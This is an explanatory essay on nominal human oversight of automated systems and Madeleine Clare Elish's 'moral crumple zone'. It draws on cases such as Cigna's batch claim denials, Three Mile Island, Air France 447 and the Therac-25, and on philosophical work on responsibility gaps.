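# Nominal human control of automated systems and the moral crumple zone

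## What it means to be in control in name only

Many automated systems have an overseer, a person whose job is to approve what the system proposes, monitor it as it runs, or override it when it goes wrong. Control is nominal when the overseer formally holds this role but cannot in practice change what the system does. The American health insurer Cigna provides a well-documented example.

In many US states, a doctor must review an insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. The newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, examined internal records of how Cigna handled this step for a large class of fairly cheap tests. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted procedures and marked the mismatches for denial. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months, they rejected more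 than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month of 2022.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that the system existed to speed up payments, and rejected the description of doctors denying claims unexamined. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, who told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The doctors had medical training and, presumably, the formal power to reject a denial, but they lacked the file and the time to read it. One patient, himself a physician, contested the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer who read the medical record reversed it. A single reversal is little evidence of the error rate across 300,000 claims,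 but it shows that a reader with the file could reach a different answer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role in an automated system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person authorises the action, as when a drone waits for an operator's command to fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, as when an air-defence battery fires unless its operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person authorises or monitors individual actions once the system is running.

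Usage varies enough to cause confusion. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2013) pointed out that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as weapons with none. According to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, the European Union's expert group on AI used "on the loop" partly for people who take part in a system's design. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including some people others would describe as on the loop.

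A person can fit any of these labels and still be unable to affect the outcome. Cigna's doctors were in the loop in the strictest sense, since the denials went out over their signatures. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem with weapons in 2012 and decided to call a weapon fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to matter. Crootof and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose a definition that includes people who cannot do the job, because they wanted to study how often the law puts such people in the loop.

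### Four things an overseer needs

Crootof and colleagues write that a person might legitimately answer for a decision if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. These can be regrouped into four conditions, all of which are necessary for real control. The overseer needs time to examine the case, enough understanding of the case and the system to recognise an error, authority to depart from the system's output, and a means of intervening that works.

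A person can have everything needed to take control except time. US safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. Drivers in that position know how to brake, have every right to do so and have a working pedal, but they don't have enough time to use it.

Courts in the Basque Country use a scoring tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. A judge has clear authority to disregard the score and needs only to word the ruling differently. But judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the score, and in some instances they followed it uncritically. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the case in a survey of mistaken assumptions about oversight. It was published by the European Data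 Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

The EDPS's example of missing authority is the English exams regulator Ofqual, which in 2020 used an algorithm to standardise school grades and gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. More expertise or more time would not have given it that power.

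The means of intervening can also fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. Something similar happened aboard the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017. The ship's new navigation system allowed steering control to pass between stations without the helmsmen realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was in type so small that both helmsmen missed it. The ship seemed unsteerable to them, and it collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. A failure of means was hard to tell apart from a failure of understanding here, because the steering worked but nobody knew which station controlled it.

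Most real cases are mixed like this. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Reducing workloads alone would probably have changed little in an office where the manager prohibited overrides.

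Sterz and colleagues add two conditions that concern the person more than the role: self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions because staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. But such targets also take away time and discourage staff from using their authority, so the case could as easily count as nominal control. Blame depends partly on whether an overseer lacked the will or the ability to act, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which.

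### The ironies of automation

Overseers who have time, authority and working controls may still be unable to use them, because automation changes the person as well as the task. In the classic account, which comes from industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines irony in her sense as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it.

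Her argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has only been watching may now perform like the novice. Something has probably also gone wrong when the operator has to take over, so she needs more skill than usual at a time when she has less. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults also fades, since people keep it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills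 their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The operator also has to know what the process is doing at that moment and where it is heading, which researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

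Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

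Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", and her argument about checking is the part that applies best to office work. A computer can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The overseer can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the problem, it is unclear what standard the overseer should apply.

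Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies of process plants and cockpits, and it does not measure how often overseers fail. She also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when free of time pressure, so her argument may not fully apply to a caseworker who has ample time to review a file. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, and that failures that unfold within seconds trigger an automatic response. She thought a plant should not be built if no reliable response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

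Automation bias is a separate problem, and it can affect an overseer who meets all four conditions. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. An overseer may act on bad advice, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. High agreement with a system does not alone prove bias. From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a tool for predicting reoffending and frequently followed its recommendation, but that may have been sensible if the tool was usually right. Testing for bias requires looking at cases where the recommendation was wrong and the overseer could have known. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite error of overriding correct outputs.

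### Why organisations add a person anyway

Human overseers are popular despite the difficulty of the job, partly because of a plausible mistake that Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them better, so they add a person and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. It can just as easily combine human slowness with machine inflexibility, and handing tasks back and forth creates new errors.

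The other reason is that catching errors is only one role a person may have. Crootof and colleagues list nine, which can overlap. They do not sort the roles by how much control each requires, but their descriptions allow a rough sorting.

| Role | What the person is there for | Can someone with only nominal control fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, or counteract bias | No |
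| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks down | No |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision and make it more legitimate | In appearance |
| Dignitary | To spare people the indignity of judgement by machine alone | Disputed |
| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility | Yes, as a target for blame |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Yes |
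| Friction | To slow the system down | Yes, if the approval step takes time |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | To link the system to its users | Often |

An organisation can get much of what it wants from an overseer who corrects nothing. Muney said Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors if it required them to look at each rejection, so a real review was an expense for Cigna to avoid.

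Human reviewers can still correct some of a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is a dreadful error rate, but the gap suggests that the reviewers caught some false accusations.

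Whether an overseer can fairly be held accountable depends on whether they have real control. A doctor who consults diagnostic software and then makes up her own mind can fairly answer for the diagnosis. A person without power over the outcome can still bear the legal and moral consequences, and Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish's better-known term, "moral crumple zone", refers to a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, and it adds the idea that this protects the system.

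### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of nominal control often make several accusations at once without distinguishing them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. This warning combines a claim about what overseers can do with a claim about what others hold them responsible for. Critics commonly add a claim about who benefits.

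The claim about ability is that overseers often cannot correct the system. Testing it means counting how many wrong outputs they catch and how many right ones they make wrong, and the results will vary between arrangements. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist for organisations, says that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs and carries it out.

Juries, employers, prosecutors and the public may or may not blame an overseer who had no real power. They could direct their anger at the company instead. An overseer who is blamed could also deserve some of the blame.

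The claim about benefit is that the overseer's presence shields the system, its makers or its owners. This is the hardest claim to establish because it requires comparing what happened to them with what would have happened if nobody had been in the loop. After the McCain collision, the US Navy charged the ship's captain with homicide. When reporters examined the case in 2019, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system had faced any known consequences, and the Navy had committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of it. The captain's presence appears to have shielded them, though the Navy might have been just as lenient with its suppliers if the captain had been blameless. By contrast, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, blame fell on the pilots at first, but investigators then found a design flaw in an automated flight-control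 system and established that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about it. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud conspiracy charge.

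## The moral crumple zone: Elish's argument and its critics

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, arrived at the idea of the moral crumple zone by studying aviation law. In 2015 she and Tim Hwang published *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. Autopilots took over more and more of the flying during the twentieth century, but the pilot's legal position stayed much the same. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) quotes a US regulation that for decades has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. She writes that pilots had come to share control with software and its designers, while responsibility "has not scaled accordingly".

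The 2019 article extends this observation to automated systems in general. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the machine and harms the operator. This happens only when people wrongly hold the operator responsible and the technology therefore keeps its reputation for soundness. Elish bases her argument on two accidents.

### Three Mile Island

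The second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been operating commercially for three months when part of its core melted on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two water circuits. Primary water ran through the core and picked up heat, then passed through thousands of small tubes surrounded by secondary water, which carried the heat away. If either circuit stopped, the core could overheat.

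At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the secondary water. The automatic system shut down the reactor and started backup pumps within seconds, as designed. But someone had left valves on the backup pipes closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, as intended, but jammed open, and cooling water began to drain away.

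The operators did not know this. No instrument showed directly how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off pumps that the automatic system had started. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

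Gray may well have been right, and Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this version leaves out everyone else. The clogged filters had caused trouble for weeks, and managers chose to keep the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves to save time and money. The designers had built a control room that hid the state of the water from the operators. Still, the operators had working controls and used them to disastrous effect. They could influence the outcome, but their control was badly informed.

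### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilot's stick on an A330 sends commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In the usual mode, Normal Law, the computer blocks any command that would cause a stall. If it lacks data it needs, it switches to Alternate Law, which does not have this protection.

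Ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots had to fly by hand in Alternate Law. One of them pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. Recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down, but he kept pulling. His colleague tried to take over. Neither pilot can feel the other's inputs through the sticks on an Airbus, and for a time one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

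The stall warning then added to the confusion. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. By the time the angle reached 41 degrees, the software was treating the reading as invalid and had stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and a synthetic voice announced "STALL". The warning stopped again if he mistakenly raised the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

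French accident investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news outlets focused on the finding that the pilots had lost "cognitive control". CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, the A320, in which an expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

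Elish herself says the pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, but she argues that automation had left them unable to use it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses, and their skills may have faded in the way Bainbridge described in 1983.

### What the French courts decided

French judges have spent years considering whether the pilots' errors relieved Airbus and Air France of criminal guilt. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but a higher court revived it in 2021 after families and pilots' unions appealed. A Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but ruled that a "probable causal link" to the crash was too weak for a conviction.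 The companies still had to pay civil damages.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals of Airbus and Air France and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. According to the court's summary of the ruling (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), Airbus should have provided a cockpit message explaining the fault in its first seconds, should have introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, and had been slow to warn airlines. The court also held that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash, and treated those errors as partly a result of the companies' failures.

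Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This wording is stronger than the court's summary, which describes their contribution as certain but indirect. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, equal to a few minutes of its revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Prosecutors charged no individual executives. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

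### Why only the pilot could be at fault

Elish also argues that certification, the process by which regulators approve equipment as safe, can shift blame onto the pilot. Under the US guidance she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it detects bad data, disconnects and allows that time, and the pilot then crashes, the autopilot did its job by this standard, and only the pilot can have malfunctioned. The handover itself may have caused the crash, but regulators certify the autopilot as software, and Elish says that no certificate covers its interaction with a person.

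Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from a whole system, including its managers and regulators. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In such cases, an investigator who looks for a broken part will find nothing wrong with the machine and may blame the human.

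Elish's evidence for the mechanism is thin, because the guidance she cites covers small aircraft and airships, not airliners like the A330. But the French appeal court found a related problem in Airbus's classification of the loss of airspeed data as a "major" rather than a "hazardous" failure. According to the court, this kept Europe's aviation regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training, and kept the aircraft in service. So a formal safety category did help leave the crew as the last safeguard, though Airbus had a role in choosing the category and a court later held the company responsible for it.

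### The Therac-25 and Elish's conditions

Elish does not think operators always take the blame. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician would then deliver another dose. As at Three Mile Island, misleading information led an operator to make things worse, but this time the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline in 1986 blamed a "Computer Mistake".

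She draws three conditions from the contrast. A moral crumple zone is likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. It is also more likely when the operators can tell that something is wrong. The reactor operators and the pilots knew they had an emergency, but the technicians' only sign of one was that patients reported pain. The third condition is that the system performs as its designers intended, which the Therac-25 failed to do but the other two systems, in her view, did.

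These conditions are plausible, but they fit her own cases imperfectly. A relief valve that jams open is not performing as designed. The pilots of Flight 447 also did not become the main target of blame immediately after the crash. Until searchers found the wreckage in 2011, the only clues to the cause were automatic messages from the aircraft, and the CNN story that Elish quotes dates from 2012. That is a longer delay than in the Therac-25 case. The three accidents also differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

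The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 in 1996 to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers, managers and executives contribute to a system that each person's responsibility becomes unclear. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had described the same problem among public officials in 1980. Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability in computing: software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Elish argues that a human operator may absorb the responsibility when such gaps in accountability arise, but she does not try to explain the gaps themselves.

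### Scope and related terms

Elish limits her article to cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She suggests that these perceptions can influence the law through news coverage and official reports, but she does not trace this in a particular case. Popular accounts sometimes leave out these limits. MIT Technology Review, for example, went beyond Elish's claims when it wrote that humans absorb "all legal and moral responsibility" for algorithmic accidents, however small their involvement.

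Elish means more than scapegoating. An organisation can scapegoat anyone, with or without a machine, but in a moral crumple zone the structure of the system itself directs blame away from the technology. She says this may happen "accidentally or intentionally", so nobody has to plan it.

Elish uses the term more loosely when she discusses self-driving cars. She considers the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, who fits the definition well, but also the motorists who repeatedly rear-ended Google's test cars. Google attributed all but one of its cars' accidents to human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways people did not expect, which would make the other motorists a moral crumple zone too. Those motorists had no role in overseeing the system, so on this reading the term covers almost anyone who shares a road with a self-driving car.

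Tom Lawton and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for the legal side of the problem, with doctors as their main example. Porter, Ryan and colleagues explain in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system may carry all the liability, partly because the nearest human is often the easiest party to sue. The writer Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for cases where blame disappears because an organisation hands a decision to a rule or a system, and the people it harms can find nobody who will answer for it. Blame for Cigna's batch denials could have fallen on the doctors who signed them or on nobody. Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a worker who assists a machine that ought to be assisting them. That is a complaint about working conditions, and it applies even if nothing goes wrong.

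### Objections

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a similar complaint about Elish, who starts from the accident. They argue that workers prevent most failures by constantly correcting automated systems, and that organisations then credit the machine with the reliability. Data annotators and content moderators do much of this work, and their jobs differ greatly from a pilot's. Elish could accept the point as an addition to her own, but it also makes her central judgement, that the operator had limited control, harder to test. Accident reports record failed interventions, while successful ones often leave no trace. An operator who looks powerless in a report may have prevented many earlier accidents, in which case she had more control than the report suggests.

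Others doubt that the concept is new. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, traces it to safety research that began in the 1980s. Elish herself cites the air safety expert Jerome Lederer, who had already written in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. Her main addition is the claim that blaming the operator protects the technology, but her cases support this part of her argument least. She shows that newspapers focused on the operators, but not that this protected the technology. She also notes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology escaped blame.

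Another objection follows directly from Elish's method, though it is hard to find a critic who has made it in print. She chose two accidents in which the press blamed the operators. These cases can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. In her defence, she calls the concept a "provocation" and includes a case that goes the other way, which is reasonable for an article introducing an idea. But cases chosen this way are a weak basis for her prediction that self-driving cars will "probably" create moral crumple zones.

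Companies can also blame the system itself, a practice that *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes as scapegoating. If an algorithm stays within its guaranteed margin of error, for example, its developers can treat each mistake as a fixed property of the technology rather than a result of their own choices. In a case that Medsker and Virmani describe, Air Canada even argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after it gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews experiments on whether people blame the human or the automated driver more, and their results conflict.

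A defender of Elish can reply that blaming the machine often protects the same company that blaming the operator would. Porter and colleagues make roughly this point when they warn that companies can hide behind the complexity of an AI system. But the reply does not cover cases where the company is eventually blamed, as happened after Flight 447. The pilots had families and unions arguing for them, and the head of the victims' association said after the 2026 verdict that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". A low-paid operator without that support might have continued to be blamed.

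The operators also made mistakes, and Airbus relied on this in court. Aviación al Día's *Air France and Airbus face off in court over pilots role* (2025) reports that in closing arguments Airbus repeated the investigators' criticism of the crew, while Air France, their employer, said the pilots were not responsible. The usual answer comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that operator error is a product of the environment in which the operator works, a view that *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI. People miss this in hindsight because, knowing the outcome, they see what the operator did wrong and overlook why it seemed sensible at the time.

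On its own, that answer excuses too much. Engineers and executives also work under pressure and with incomplete information, so if the environment excuses the pilots, it might excuse Airbus too. A better reason to treat Airbus differently is that it had far more opportunity to act. It knew of earlier sensor failures and, according to the appeal court, had ample means of warning airlines. The pilots had only about four minutes to respond, and an alarm sounded when they did the right thing.

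The deepest difficulty with Elish's argument lies in the word "misattributed", because blame can only go to the wrong person if there is a right way to divide it, and Elish does not supply one. Porter and colleagues come closer by setting conditions for fair moral blame. The person must have helped to cause the harm, been able in practice to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. Porter and colleagues add that a role is only appropriate if the person can perform it, and that fault is often a matter of degree.

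On these conditions the reactor operators have a good excuse, since their instruments misled them about the water. The pilots' case is harder because they helped cause the crash and could physically have pushed the nose down. Their blame depends mostly on whether their training had prepared them to see that they should. The 2023 and 2026 judgments both found Air France negligent in preparing its crews, which supports sharing the blame but does not determine how much of it belongs to the pilots.

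*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers a numerical benchmark for causal responsibility, based on how much an operator's own judgement contributes to the result. In one control-room scenario, the alarm system was so much better than the operators that a rational operator would always obey it. Their measured responsibility was therefore zero, but senior managers considered them much more responsible. This is a clearer example of misattribution than either of Elish's accidents, but it concerns only causal responsibility. An operator who rightly follows the alarm may still have other duties, such as reporting when it starts to behave strangely.

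## When it is fair to hold a nominal controller responsible

Most philosophical accounts of fair blame include two of the conditions that Porter and colleagues list, control over the outcome and knowledge of what one is doing. Drawing on the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that responsible people know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) write in *Artificial agents* that a person who did not know she was doing wrong can still be to blame if she should have known, which matters for overseers. She is not to blame if she has an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that was not her fault.

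### Approving a wrong output in seconds

Suppose a Cigna doctor signs a batch of denials without opening the files, and one of the denials is wrong. She has control in a limited sense, because the denial needs her signature and she could withhold it. But without reading the files, she can't tell which denials are wrong, so she can't use this power to block only those. Her decision to sign therefore doesn't meet Matthias's requirement of a choice based on the facts.

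Her knowledge is also partial, since she knows that she is denying a claim but not that the insurer ought to pay it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar example from the philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a hiring manager, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not, and he cannot see its reasoning. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly to blame for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating.

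The doctor has a weaker excuse than Herbert because she knows that nobody has read the files and could expect some of the denials to be wrong. It may therefore be fair to blame her for signing unread, even if she could not have known about this particular patient. If she had time to open the file and did not bother, she should have known. If her employer made reading impossible, her responsibility depends on why she signed at all.

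A nominal controller who could not have prevented an error may still be to blame for an earlier choice. A driver whose car hands back control less than a second before impact can do nothing by then, but she may have chosen to look away a minute earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. Their standard example is a drunk driver, who cannot drive properly by the time he crashes but could have stayed out of the car. Indirect blame can also fall on someone else, such as the manager who decided how many files a doctor would sign in an hour.

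### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operator who runs a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual tells her what the machine will do and so gives her control over it. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility falls on the manufacturer. He argues that machines which learn upset this arrangement:

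1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. A human supervisor often cannot make up for this, because the machine is too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
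4. Some machines will therefore cause harm for which nobody can justly be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, since the lift had adjusted itself to the building. Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no pathologist. Matthias dismisses having an expert verify each diagnosis, arguing that nobody would need the machine if experts were available. He does not consider that an organisation might add a person to sign off on diagnoses they are unable to check.

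Matthias's argument is weak where it infers from a machine's unpredictable behaviour that no one is responsible for it. A lift maker who cannot predict which passenger will be stranded may still know that some will. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle the question of responsibility. But people are often held responsible for risks without knowing who will get hurt, as drunk drivers are.

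Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the worry to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and he considers in turn everyone who might answer for it:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
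3. The commanding officer cannot, because her orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine cannot, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
5. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

Sparrow's argument applies only to a weapon that acts on its own reasons. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) observe in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that it did not apply to any of the remote or semi-autonomous military robots that existed at the time, because their human users could be held responsible for what the robots did. Most overseers work with systems much simpler than the aircraft Sparrow describes.

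Sparrow did consider overseers, though. He thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until faster combat and vulnerable communication links pushed armed forces to drop the requirement. He also saw that approval might not settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer that turns sensor data into icons marking friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot can still be responsible if the icon is wrong, and leaves the question open.

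### How a gap can produce a crumple zone

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a moral crumple zone, an operator gets more blame than they deserve, which can happen without a gap. If the French appeal court was right about Flight 447, for example, Airbus and Air France could fairly have been blamed all along. People can redirect misplaced blame once they find out who is at fault, but in a true gap, only a change made before the harm could have helped.

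A responsibility gap can still produce a crumple zone. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites earlier work by the legal philosopher John Danaher on the desire for a scapegoat, which may grow when people cannot find a legitimate target for their anger. An overseer is an easy scapegoat because her name is on the approval, while the programmers are far away and can say that nobody could have predicted the error. Even if there is no real gap, a public that believes the machine was unpredictable may blame the overseer without asking who set her time limit. This account is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often blame moves this way.

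Institutions can also deliberately hold a nominal controller responsible. Sparrow notes that armed forces could insist that the officer who orders an autonomous weapon into action is responsible for whatever it does. The victims' families would then have someone to hold responsible, but the officer might go to prison for a decision she did not control. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Kevin Jon Heller's case for autonomous weapons, also warns against misplacing responsibility, and against treating accountability gaps as inevitable.

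### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four forms of responsibility, each of which AI can undermine.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | An avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
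| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government agency that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

They add that responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that learns. The problem of many hands already produces them in bureaucracies and companies, and AI makes the problem worse. Their argument therefore also covers the simple matching and scoring tools that many overseers use, which Matthias's argument leaves out.

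Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that the four gaps belong together, since they have different causes and solving one may leave another in place. Explaining a decision, for example, does not identify anyone to blame for it. A system that displays its reasons would help the doctor overseeing it to answer her patient's questions, but it would also make it easier to say that she should have noticed a mistake. If she still has only a second or two for each case, the display makes her seem more responsible without giving her more control.

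### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a standard for keeping people responsible. It adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory of individual responsibility to whole systems, meaning the technology together with the people and rules around it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that one can always trace an outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. Kozlovski explains that later work specifies that this person must understand the system's capabilities and appreciate her own moral responsibility for what it does.

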